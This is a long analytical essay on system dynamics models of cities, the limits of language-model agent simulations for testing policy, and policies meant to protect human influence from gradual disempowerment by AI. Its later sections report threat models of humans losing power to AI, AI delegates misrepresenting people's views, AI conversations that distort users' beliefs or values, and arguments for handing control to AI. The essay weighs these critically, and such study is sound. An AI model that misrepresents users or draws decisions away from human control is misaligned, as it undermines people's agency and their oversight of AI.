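Ida Hoos, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached a similar conclusion before the city model was published. In *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, Hoos (1968) argued that social systems differ from weapons and spacecraft in ways that matter for systems analysis. People disagree about what a welfare system is for, and it looks different to an administrator, a recipient and a politician. Nobody finishes solving a problem such as health or transport, so analysts stop at an arbitrary point, usually when the money runs out. They also concentrate on what they can count. Comparing costs with benefits does not help, Hoos wrote,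 because analysts have no agreed way to decide who pays and who benefits.

She also thought the market for such studies protected bad work. California had given four contracts to aerospace companies, partly because it expected cuts in defence jobs. Consultants wanted further contracts, and officials did not want to admit they had wasted money. The experts who reviewed a study often belonged to the same profession as those who wrote it, and outsiders usually could not get the final report.

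Hoos gave few details of particular studies, so her talk is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of how often that conflict led to bad advice. Forrester's model received tougher scrutiny than she thought usual, because HUD put some of his harshest critics on the committee that judged it. Hoos wanted specialists in each subject, including behavioural scientists, to take part in every study, so she was not rejecting expertise.

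In her 1972 book on systems analysis, which Wood quotes, Hoos complained that Forrester's own comparison of policies was intuitive, because he called some results desirable and others undesirable without explaining why. If she was right, Forrester used a model instead of intuition to predict a policy's results but still relied on intuition to rank them.

The planning scholar Douglass Lee attacked large urban models more broadly in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973). He concluded that they had generally achieved none of their goals. For each purpose modellers offered, he thought there was either a cheaper way to get better information or a more useful question to ask. Orchard-Hays, in *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively*, mentions US government surveys in which agencies that had sponsored or used large models were dissatisfied because they could not use them properly.

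Neither criticism shows that officials do better without a model. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, who share the concern about size, recommend models with a few stocks and no more than seven or eight major feedback loops. Officials can understand a model of that size and explain it to others. But a small model leaves more out, so the choice of what to include matters more.

### Assumptions that look like facts

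The diagrams in *Urban Dynamics* can make political choices look technical. The main one shows the nine stocks as identical rectangles and the flows as identical valves. One valve is slum demolition, so tearing down poor people's homes looks like the same kind of event as a business growing old. Only the lowest class of housing has a demolition valve. The diagram also includes a public building programme for the underemployed, while similar programmes for the other two classes appear only in more detailed diagrams. A reader could easily think that demolition is a natural process and housing aid interferes with it, although a government can choose more or less of either.

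Forrester may not have intended this. He had used the same symbols for companies, and he printed the equations so that readers could check them.

The computer game SimCity came out in 1989 and sold millions of copies, but its players could not check its equations. BatesLine's *Logic Mag* (2019) quotes an article by Kevin Baker on how Forrester's theories helped the game's designer, Will Wright, turn his static maps of buildings and roads into a model of a growing city.

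In SimCity, the player is a mayor who zones land and sets taxes without having to persuade a council. Players learn the rules by watching what happens. If residents leave after a tax increase, players learn to keep taxes low, but they don't see how strong the designer made that effect or why. Some players may have applied such lessons to real cities, though others surely treated them as the rules of a game. BatesLine reports Baker's complaint that Forrester's model encourages governments to leave cities alone, but SimCity is an odd way to convey that message because its mayor plans almost everything.

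### Letting people argue with the model

Forrester's best reply to his critics is that politicians who reject computer models still rely on models in their heads, which nobody can inspect. Because he wrote his assumptions down, other researchers could add suburbs to his model, separate derelict buildings from habitable ones, and publish the results. This is a strong argument for requiring modellers to publish their assumptions, but it is not a reason to do what they recommend.

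Forrester later put more emphasis on persuasion. In a 2007 article that Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues quote, he wrote that no decision makers had "the power and courage" to reverse established policies against public expectations. Modellers therefore had to win public support before they could influence governments. He blamed his own profession for having so little influence. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues searched twenty leading journals of public administration, they found only seven system dynamics articles from the previous ten years.

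One attempt to deal with this is group model building, in which the people who have to agree on a policy help to build the model. Participants typically describe the problem and suggest what affects what, and the modellers turn their account into equations and show them the results. Participants can contribute knowledge that the modellers lack, but also mistakes. In the New York welfare project, for example, the officials' low estimate of their own influence may explain why the model failed to predict the falling caseload.

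Alfeld's projects offer some evidence on whether taking part changes decisions.

| Place | Who worked with the models | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston | Alfeld's group, which presented criticisms of the city's plan at lunches | The project failed to influence the plan |
| Concord | A small group of influential residents | The town limited housing growth |
| Marlborough, Massachusetts | Nobody in the city; Alfeld used the theory without naming it | The council and citizens' groups backed his plan |
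| Palm Coast, Florida | The developer's planners | The planners prevailed over the sales staff |

Palm Coast is the clearest case of a model affecting a decision. The sales staff wanted to sell mainly to retired people, while the planners wanted more families. Alfeld has no doubt that the planners would have lost without the model. The developer also used it to ask state officials to let it build fewer affordable homes at the start, arguing that the other houses would become cheaper as they aged. Work on the model was most intense before hearings and slackened once the developer had its permits. Taking part in this work helped the planners understand the model but did not make the model impartial.

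Alfeld became Marlborough's planning director and wrote a plan that followed nearly all of Forrester's ideas for reviving a city. He never mentioned *Urban Dynamics* or simulation. Residents could judge the plan's street repairs, small parks and woodland purchases on their merits, but they could not question a theory they didn't know he was using.

These cases are weak evidence that participation changes minds. Concord's group already wanted to stop growth before it saw a model, and Boston's planners had their own plan to defend. Alfeld was involved in every project, and he didn't compare any of the places with a similar one that had no model. In a better test, officials would state their preferred policy, some would build a model while others discussed the same evidence without one, and then all of them would state their preference again. If the model builders changed their minds more often,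 researchers would still have to find out whether the new choices worked better.

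## Can societies of AI agents test policies better than Forrester's equations?

Forrester's city model tracked only totals, such as the number of underemployed people, not individuals. Some newer simulations use a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to generate each person's behavior separately. Researchers who build these artificial societies hope governments and companies will use them to test policies before adopting them.

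### From totals to individuals

Agent-based modelling came after Forrester's equations and before societies of AI agents. The modeller writes rules for individuals, or agents, and a computer works out what happens when all the agents follow their rules. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method to Thomas Schelling's models of segregation in the early 1970s, in which households move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group.

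Simulating individuals can reveal outcomes that averages hide. Suppose 100 households live on a street. One is about to leave anyway, another will leave once one household has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on. All 100 eventually leave. If the second household instead waits until two others have gone, only one household leaves, although the average patience on the street has hardly changed. An equation based on the average would predict nearly the same result in both cases.

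Someone still has to write the rules, and Larooij and Törnberg note that many modellers assumed rules that made sense to them. A language model removes much of this work. The modeller describes a person and a situation in ordinary words and asks what the person would do, and the model generates an answer from patterns it learned in training.

### One simulation, step by step

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated ways of getting Twitter users to engage with reliable news. It ran 13,835 agents through the same cycle 20 times.

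| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Persona | The program draws an age, gender and level of education from real population figures, and the model invents a name |
| Memory | The model receives a record of what the agent saw and did in up to five earlier rounds |
| Observation | The agent gets a feed of 40 real posts |
| Action | The model decides which posts to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow |
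| Aggregate outcome | The researchers count how often each group of agents engaged with news |

Each agent had either an ordinary feed or one of four altered feeds.

| Feed | News engagements per agent per round |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added at random positions | 0.23 |
| Two news posts added under a celebrity's name | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added at random positions | 0.36 |
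| Two news posts added in first and third place | 1.62 |

A post's position made by far the biggest difference, but part of that effect may come from how the model processes text. A person scrolls down a feed, while the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give some parts more weight than others. Even on the ordinary feed, 70 per cent of engagements went to the first three posts. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect.

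### Bigger societies

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a small simulated town. News of a Valentine's Day party and a mayoral election spread as the agents talked, and over two simulated days the share of possible pairs who knew each other rose from about 17 to 74 per cent. The agents behaved plausibly, but the town did not represent any real place, so nobody could check its predictions.

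*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents in a city with transport, jobs, shops and social contacts. The agents' needs and emotions influence what they do next. In one example, an agent commutes to the office, compares prices on the way to lunch, messages a friend, prepares a budget and goes home to cook dinner.

The researchers paid every agent $1,000 a month to test a universal basic income. Spending rose and depression scores fell, as in a real experiment in Texas. They also simulated Hurricane Dorian in Columbia, South Carolina, with 1,000 agents. The share of residents who travelled dropped from 70–90 per cent to about 30 per cent and then recovered. The simulated daily trips roughly followed real mobility records.

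These are easy tests, because almost anyone could predict that people travel less in a hurricane and spend more when they have more money. It is harder to predict how prices and wages would change if everyone received a basic income. An experiment that pays only a limited group can't measure those changes, so there is nothing to compare the simulation with.

Another of their results looks doubtful. When agents received only messages that opposed their views on gun control, 89 per cent became more moderate and the other 11 per cent changed sides. Real people are more stubborn, and an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

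Adding agents does not solve this kind of problem. *OASIS* (2024) can simulate up to a million social media users, and Guan, He and colleagues raise that to a billion agents in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between the number of agents and the accuracy of each one, and some actions in OASIS don't involve a language model. According to Larooij and Törnberg, agents in OASIS copied earlier likes and dislikes more readily than people do, and any agents added to the simulation would share that bias.

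### Survey answers, experiments and new policies

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to play that person. In the original results, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites, the agents matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A 2026 revision uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and compares several kinds of information.

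| Basis for the prediction | Correct survey answers |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Agents built from demographics alone did barely better than someone who always chose the most common answer. Many simulations, including the one by Li and colleagues, use such agents.

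The interviews did not help to predict how participants behaved in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice in each game was at least as accurate as using the agents, which tended too much towards whatever earned the most money. This is a serious weakness for testing policy, because migrants, drivers and employers all respond to incentives.

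Language models seem to do better at predicting the results of experiments. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 70 experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues used, the agents largely got the relative sizes of the effects right, but their typical effect was about five times too large.

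A model can rank experiments well and still get the direction of a policy's effect wrong. In the earlier algebra, a policy with a benefit of 10 and a side effect of 12 backfired. A simulation that made the benefit five times too large and the side effect four times too large would show 50 and 48, so the policy would look like a success.

Predicting how a society will respond to a new policy is harder still, because people also react to one another and to changing prices, sometimes for decades. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) distinguishes reproducing known findings from simulating new social processes, which often can't be compared with human data. Forrester's claims about housing concern new processes of this kind. Asking agents for their opinions does not make up for the missing data. In *Conditional Endorsement*, simulated adults judge Canada's national AI strategy, which may help predict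 how people will receive the strategy but not what it will do.

### Six attempts to fix social media

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, found a counterintuitive result much like Forrester's. They built a simple platform with 500 agents, with personas from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, an agent could write a post, repost something or follow someone. The platform soon developed familiar problems. About 92 per cent of follows stayed within the same political camp, a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of the followers, and more partisan users were slightly more popular.

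The researchers then tried six remedies, each in a more extreme form than a company would plausibly adopt. One was a chronological feed, which replaced strangers' popular posts with their newest ones. The most popular user's follower count fell from about 203 to 56, but the correlation between how extreme users were and how many followers they had rose. The feed therefore spread attention more evenly but seemed to backfire by increasing the influence of extreme users.

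Another remedy promoted posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning. It raised the share of follows between camps from about 8 to 13 per cent and weakened the link between extremity and influence, but it also made attention slightly more concentrated. Showing people more posts from the other side changed very little.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The correlation depends on both how many more followers extreme users have and how widely follower counts vary. If extreme users' advantage stays the same while the spread of follower counts halves, the correlation doubles. The chronological feed made follower counts much more equal and left their average at 6.9, so the correlation could have risen without extreme users gaining any followers.

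They also conclude that the problems may come more from the basic structure of following and reposting than from algorithms. This fits the political sorting, which persisted under all six remedies. It fits the inequality less well, because the original platform already promoted popular posts, and attention became much more equal when that promotion stopped. In *PolicySim* (2026), polarisation among the agents increased when the researchers applied a recommendation algorithm.

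The result would be hard to check on real people. Researchers have worked with platforms to give some users a chronological feed, but because everyone else's feed stayed the same, such an experiment can't show who would gain influence if the whole platform changed. A platform could instead randomly choose entire communities whose members mostly follow one another, much as researchers randomised whole towns in the French job scheme. An easier check would be to repeat the six remedies with other language models. Larooij and Törnberg tried two other models, but only on the original platform, where both produced the same general pattern.

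### Why a convincing simulation can be wrong

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Some researchers asked a language model to judge. None of the studies properly tested how much the results depended on the settings, and most ran the simulation only once. Some studies did compare their simulations with reality, but on the wrong measure. For example, simulated posts may be worded much like real ones, but this is little evidence of how a new feed would affect whom people follow.

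Comparing numbers is better, but the test also has to be hard to pass. Li and colleagues compared their agents with people in a YouTube experiment. For each percentage point that news gained in people's feeds, its share of their viewing rose by 1.36 points. The corresponding figures for the agents' engagements were 1.33 when the researchers added two posts and 1.11 when they added four. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents who chose posts at random would have scored 1. News would have made up the same share of their choices as of their feed.

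Simulated people are often too similar to one another, which *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls the "average persona" problem. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20. People's choices vary widely, while language models nearly always pick 19 or 20.

This can ruin a forecast that depends on unusual people. Suppose a household moves to a city only if its wish to do so is at least two standard deviations above average. If those wishes follow a bell curve, about 23 households in 1,000 would move. Park and colleagues found that answers from demographic agents had 70 per cent of the real spread, and answers from agents with interview and survey data had 87 per cent. If the wish to move were compressed in the same way, a simulation would predict 2 movers with the demographic agents and 11 with the others.

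The errors can also be worse for some groups than for others. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that models overrepresent the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people, and warn that they may give everyone in a minority group the same stereotyped views. Training models to please users can also make them more trusting and agreeable than real people, which might explain why the agents in the gun control test were so easy to persuade.

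A language model's training data may also include how past events turned out. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that agents might reproduce real events from that data. A model playing a tenant who moves into Pruitt-Igoe in 1954 was probably trained on text saying that the city began to demolish it in 1972. Hurricane Dorian struck in 2019, so the training data for the agents in Columbia may have included its outcome too. *GPS-Bench* (2026) scores simulated policymakers against what real ones did, which is a stricter standard than plausibility, but comparison with the historical record can't rule out this kind of hindsight. Li and colleagues suggest making predictions with the simulation before running the experiment with people.

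Results also depend on the model and the prompt, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Park and colleagues found that demographic agents running on the older GPT-4o varied almost as much as real people, while those running on Claude Opus 5.5 did not. A newer model therefore does not always imitate people better. A company may also withdraw or change a model before anyone can repeat the study.

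### Compared with the 1969 city

Agent societies can include influences that Forrester left out, such as race. The modeller can mention a person's race, relatives in another city or refused mortgage in an agent's description instead of writing an equation for each. But the modeller still has to decide how builders, employers and tax authorities respond, and what to leave out of the model. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, for example, users can't leave the platform, although a dull feed might drive real users away.

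Calibration has improved more for individuals than for societies. Forrester based his numbers on conversations, while Park and colleagues could check their agents against more than a thousand people. However, *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that most work of this kind is still not calibrated against what people do outside surveys and experiments. Even extensive data about individuals would not show whether a simulated city declines at the right speed.

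Choosing goals is as hard as it was in 1969. Someone who mainly wants attention spread more equally would choose the chronological feed, while someone who wants extreme users to have less influence would prefer the feed that promotes empathy and reasoning. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Simulated welfare recipients might have given Forrester a view of Boston that his businessmen and developers lacked, but real ones could also have objected to how he measured success.

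Societies of language-model agents are much harder to inspect than Forrester's equations. Jarzynka could set one of Forrester's multipliers to 1 and see that the housing result still held. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) notes that rule-based agents have the same advantage, because the modeller's assumptions are written into their rules. A language model has no equation or rule that researchers can change in this way. They can alter the prompt or ask an agent for its reasons, but a sensible reason may have little to do with what produced the choice. The simulations are also slow. A single run with 500 agents took Larooij and Törnberg several hours, so they could not test many alternative settings.

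None of these studies compares an agent society with a system dynamics model on the same policy. New York's toll would have been a good chance to do so. Before it began, one team could have simulated drivers with a language model, another could have written equations for traffic, and city officials could have made their own forecasts. All three could then have checked their predictions against the 11 per cent fall in vehicle entries, which could not have been in any model's training data. The next city to introduce a toll could run this test if the teams published their predictions and the exact model version beforehand. Until agent societies do well in such tests, they are best used as Anthis and colleagues recommend, in pilot studies where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false alarm.

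## Could measures to protect human influence from AI backfire?

AI research has raised Forrester's question about another kind of decline, the loss of human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI system seizing power. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but people also have influence because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody loses the right to vote. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", and that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them.

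### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs to AI may organise against it, as English textile workers did against power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for protection from AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so people might lose influence in some and keep it in others.

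This objection is serious, because a model with only reinforcing loops will show decline almost regardless of the numbers put into it. Jedlička overstates it slightly, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider how governments might correct the problem. Resistance can also fail, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Tom Davidson makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI reliably does what its owners want, the people who own capital and run governments will stay in control, so the more likely danger is a small elite with too much power. It makes little difference to people outside that elite whether they lose influence to it or to AI.

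*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit's reply to Davidson suggests that keeping such formal powers may not be enough, since Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter answered that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since removing it took rebellions and an execution.

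### Shifted burdens

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI to support the people it replaces, the obvious remedy for lost wages, may only shift the burden from the economy to the state. Citizens would come to rely on the government for support, while the government would no longer need their taxes.

| | Before automation | After automation, with redistribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State revenue that comes from people's earnings | 60% | 5% |
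| Household income that comes from the state | 15% | 80% |

If a tenth of workers went on strike or emigrated, the state would lose about 6 per cent of its revenue before automation but only 0.5 per cent afterwards. If the state cut its payments by a tenth, households would lose 1.5 per cent of their income before automation and 8 per cent afterwards. The programme has replaced the lost wages, but citizens now have much less bargaining power.

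This resembles the "shifting the burden" archetype and what Hirschman called the jeopardy thesis, so it needs the same scrutiny as older warnings of that kind. In the example, automation removes the state's need for taxpayers whether or not the state redistributes income. Without redistribution, citizens would have neither bargaining power nor an income. Redistribution backfires only if it leaves citizens with less influence than they would have without it. This could happen if the state spent AI revenue on closer policing, or if comfortable people stopped defending their rights while they still could.

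Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rules that limit AI's influence directly, and regard most of them as stopgaps. Following such rules means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the more they gain by evading or repealing the rules. Evasion is a balancing response that grows stronger as AI becomes more useful. Evasion alone can make a rule useless but not harmful, and a rule that works for ten years may still provide valuable time.

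### Taxing AI and sharing the money

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask which policies would still reduce inequality if AI could do every essential task. In their model, output depends on physical capital, K, and on mental work, which people (H) or AI can supply:

Output = F(K, G(H, AI))

Production needs both capital and mental work. Once AI is plentiful and can replace human thinking, physical capital such as computer chips and robots becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100 per cent. Taxes on wages would then raise very little revenue. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour giving everyone a share of capital, or paying everyone a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

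These two policies differ in how much they shift the burden. A government can cut a basic income in its next budget, but it can take away capital people already own only by confiscating it. Davidson suggested giving everyone money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the yearly return. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. That is true, but confiscation is more noticeable than a budget cut, so people would have a better chance of resisting it.

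*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares two uses of AI tax revenue. Paying it to citizens reduced inequality most but built up no public savings. Putting it in a sovereign fund brought more ownership back from abroad but reduced inequality less in the near term. A fund also leaves the claim on AI wealth with the state, the dependence Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process. At a 10 per cent rate, a company would owe $0.10 for every dollar of tokens it bills to final customers. The cloud firms that run the models would check the company's figures. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself.

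Companies could respond by under-reporting tokens, by running open models on their own computers where no cloud firm can count the tokens, or by passing the cost on to customers, some of whom could then no longer afford AI. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably check for the first two.

They also warn that governments will neglect citizens once most revenue comes from AI, although the tax they propose would add to that revenue. They want to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to do so, but elsewhere they suggest phasing it in only when AI profits reach "transformative levels", to protect innovation. A legislature could pass the law early with a late start date, but companies would then have years to lobby for its repeal.

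The closest evidence on how such revenue affects citizens comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or other resources instead of taxes. Many researchers have linked oil wealth to a lack of democracy. Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better evidence that a government can make people fairly comfortable without giving them much say.

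Norway, which Irwin and colleagues also count as a rentier state, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may protect citizens when a state's sources of revenue change. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily, and a fully automated economy would have few workers to tax. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that established democracies will continue for at least a while after cheap AI labour removes a major reason to serve citizens. A few years of successful redistribution would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement was safe.

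### Putting a person in charge

A law could require a person to approve important decisions, such as refusing someone a benefit, so that somebody who understands the case can stop a mistake. But reviewers would probably come under pressure to approve cases faster. Suppose an agency has one reviewer, who spends 8 minutes on each case and finishes 60 in a 480-minute day. If AI prepares 480 cases a day, the agency must either hire seven more reviewers or cut the time for each case to one minute.

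A law requiring a person to sign every AI decision loses its benefit if the reviewers hurry, and it backfires if officials rely on it instead of a better safeguard. Suppose AI makes 10 serious errors in every 1,000 decisions, an outside audit catches 6 of them, and a hurried reviewer would catch 2. If the legislature drops the audit because a person now signs every decision, the number of uncorrected errors doubles from 4 to 8. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects AI regulation in general to backfire in a similar way, because companies learn to satisfy the formal requirements while the harm moves elsewhere. Paz bases this on the theory of complex systems and does not measure how often it happens.

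Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how readily people defer to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, they searched 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, make their value judgements for them or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

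The study covered private users, who often asked about relationships, so it can't show how often officials with a duty to check a machine's work would defer to it. It does suggest that a user's satisfaction is a poor test of whether that user is still making the decisions.

### Protecting culture

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural loss will be the hardest to notice, because culture shapes what people want. Sahoo proposes citizen assemblies with binding authority over AI systems that produce or recommend culture. Companies would need approval before releasing new kinds of system and have to keep their output diverse.

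Audiences could respond by turning to AI content from other countries. Companies would also develop products faster than assemblies that meet in 18-month cycles could review them. The approval rule addresses this problem, but it would also delay harmless products.

Rules meant to protect human influence from AI could backfire by giving officials power over the news, stories and art that people use to criticise officials. Sahoo warns that rules based on one dominant culture would speed up the loss of all the others. Jedlička cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive questions, as one would expect under the country's content rules. Those rules show that a government can use control over AI content to protect itself, though China did not adopt them to protect human influence.

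Davidson thinks culture needs less protection because people would still choose what to watch and read, and would avoid copying anyone AI content had visibly harmed. Kulveit replied that culture largely creates the preferences people use to choose. If he is right, Sahoo's assemblies have the same weakness as consumers, because their members' preferences would come from the culture they were judging.

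### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests and keep up with other AI systems. A delegate might read a 2,000-page bill overnight and object to a clause that would cut its owner's pension. Davidson similarly thinks that giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests could solve many problems of overseeing the state.

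But other people and companies will have delegates too. Irwin and colleagues cite research on "agentic inequality", meaning differences in the availability, quality and number of AI agents people can use. Suppose a citizen's delegate makes the citizen's case twice as persuasive, while a company's delegates make its case four times as persuasive. The citizen has lost ground to the company, but would have lost more without a delegate, so this is an offset.

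AI delegates could backfire if they misrepresent people. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest but has little time, and so asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates that person's view, officials receive an opinion the person does not hold. With millions of delegates, a government could claim public support that does not exist. Without them, it would at least know that most people had said nothing.

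### Early signs of failure

All four measures could work at first and do harm later. The delays and signs below are rough suggestions, because no government has tried these measures in a highly automated society.

| Measure | When harm might appear | What would show failure early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redistribution | After years or decades, as earnings disappear from the tax base | Payments fall behind AI revenue, or officials attach political conditions to them |
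| Human oversight | Within months, as caseloads grow | Reviewers approve errors that auditors have planted |
| Protection of culture | After up to a generation | Regulators act against criticism of the government more often than against deceptive content |
| AI delegates | After years, as people stop following the issues | People disagree with, or cannot explain, the positions their delegates took |

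Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track human influence directly, and Sahoo proposes an index for culture that is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI culture is. A rise in one score can hide a fall in another. With equal weights, the index would not change if human creation fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while diversity rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Sahoo's proposal avoids this by requiring a review whenever any score drops sharply.

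### Would developers simply leave?

A common objection to AI rules is that they drive developers to countries with weaker rules. Paz expects companies to move activities across borders to escape regulation. Irwin and colleagues cite research that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower taxes, but that research predates 2025 and does not concern AI rules.

A company could not avoid a token tax by moving, because a government would collect it where the customers are. To avoid the tax, the company would have to give up those customers. Countries may find political pressure harder to resist than the threat of companies moving. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services. In June 2025, after the United States broke off trade talks, Canada announced that it would drop its digital services tax.

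The European Union has had more success. Irwin and colleagues note that it adopted its privacy law and AI Act despite American opposition. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, although Meta refused. A large market can apparently keep foreign companies under its rules, while a smaller country may have to join others, as Irwin and colleagues recommend. But we can't tell from a signature where a company will do its research in ten years. Neither Paz nor Irwin and colleagues measure how much AI development has moved because of regulation.

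The rule may still reduce total risk even if some developers leave. Suppose ten developers each create 10 units of risk, and the rule cuts this to 6 for those that stay. If four move to a country without the rule and still create 10 units each, the total falls from 100 to 76. It rises above 100 only if those four average more than 16 units each, perhaps because their new government encourages a race. Citizens of the stricter country could still lose influence, because they would no longer have a say over the developers that left.

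### Should people hand policy to AI?

If people misjudge feedback and delay as badly as they did in the laboratory, letting AI choose policies looks sensible, but people lose some influence with each choice they hand over.

Davidson thinks people should accept this if the AI is well aligned, meaning it reliably serves human interests. Such a system could be less selfish and more competent than people, and refusing to hand over control could be "a grave mistake". In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good, and compared it to the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution. The comparison is weak for anyone who cares mainly about humans, because aristocrats lost power to other humans.

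Kulveit asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, politicians would end up approving whatever it proposed, and if it served the president personally, a republic would turn into a dictatorship. Even a well-aligned AI could therefore take influence away from citizens.

People can still lose influence when AI is limited to giving advice, because an adviser whom everyone obeys is making the decisions. The belief that a system is safe if it only answers questions comes from older proposals for confining AI, according to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026).

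*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes reserving some important decisions for people even where AI would choose better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions only delayed this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo built the loss of capacity into the model, so these figures are not a forecast for real institutions.

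The laboratory experiments are also weaker evidence for handing decisions to AI than they first seem. People did better at some tasks when experimenters showed them the relevant stocks or gave them practice, so AI could help legislators judge a bill instead of judging it for them. It might let them test the bill in several independently built simulations and see which assumptions made the results differ. Legislators would still depend on whoever built the simulations, but they could use those differences to question the builders' assumptions.

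### Waiting is also a policy

Adopting none of these measures also carries risks. Growiec and colleagues expect that without redistribution, most of the gains from AI could go to a narrow group. The Oxford economist Carvalho warns that without suitable measures, inequality would far exceed anything people have experienced, and that the expected surge in growth might not happen.

Davidson argues for leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. Waiting is reasonable for technical measures that a government can add at any time, but riskier for measures that powerful groups will oppose, because citizens may have less power to demand them later.

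In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. People who hand decisions to AI are not permanently disempowered if they can still replace the systems or change the rules. This test is useful for judging protective measures as well as inaction. For example, keeping enough trained staff to run a benefits office without AI preserves people's ability to take back control, but a state fund that citizens can't control may reduce it.

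If a rule restricts one use of AI, companies will look for others, much as drivers fill the road space that a new bus service frees. New York's toll kept working because returning drivers still had to pay it. A tax on each use of AI would likewise still apply when companies switched to other uses.

But the evidence on roads came from comparing hundreds of cities over decades, and no similar evidence exists for a society in which AI does most of the work. The low rate of harm in trials of social programmes is no guide either, because those programmes were too small to change who holds power. AI may also change what people want, whereas widening a road doesn't change commuters' goal of getting to work. Most importantly, New York can cancel its toll if it does more harm than good, but if a measure to protect citizens' influence fails, they may not have enough influence left to repeal it.
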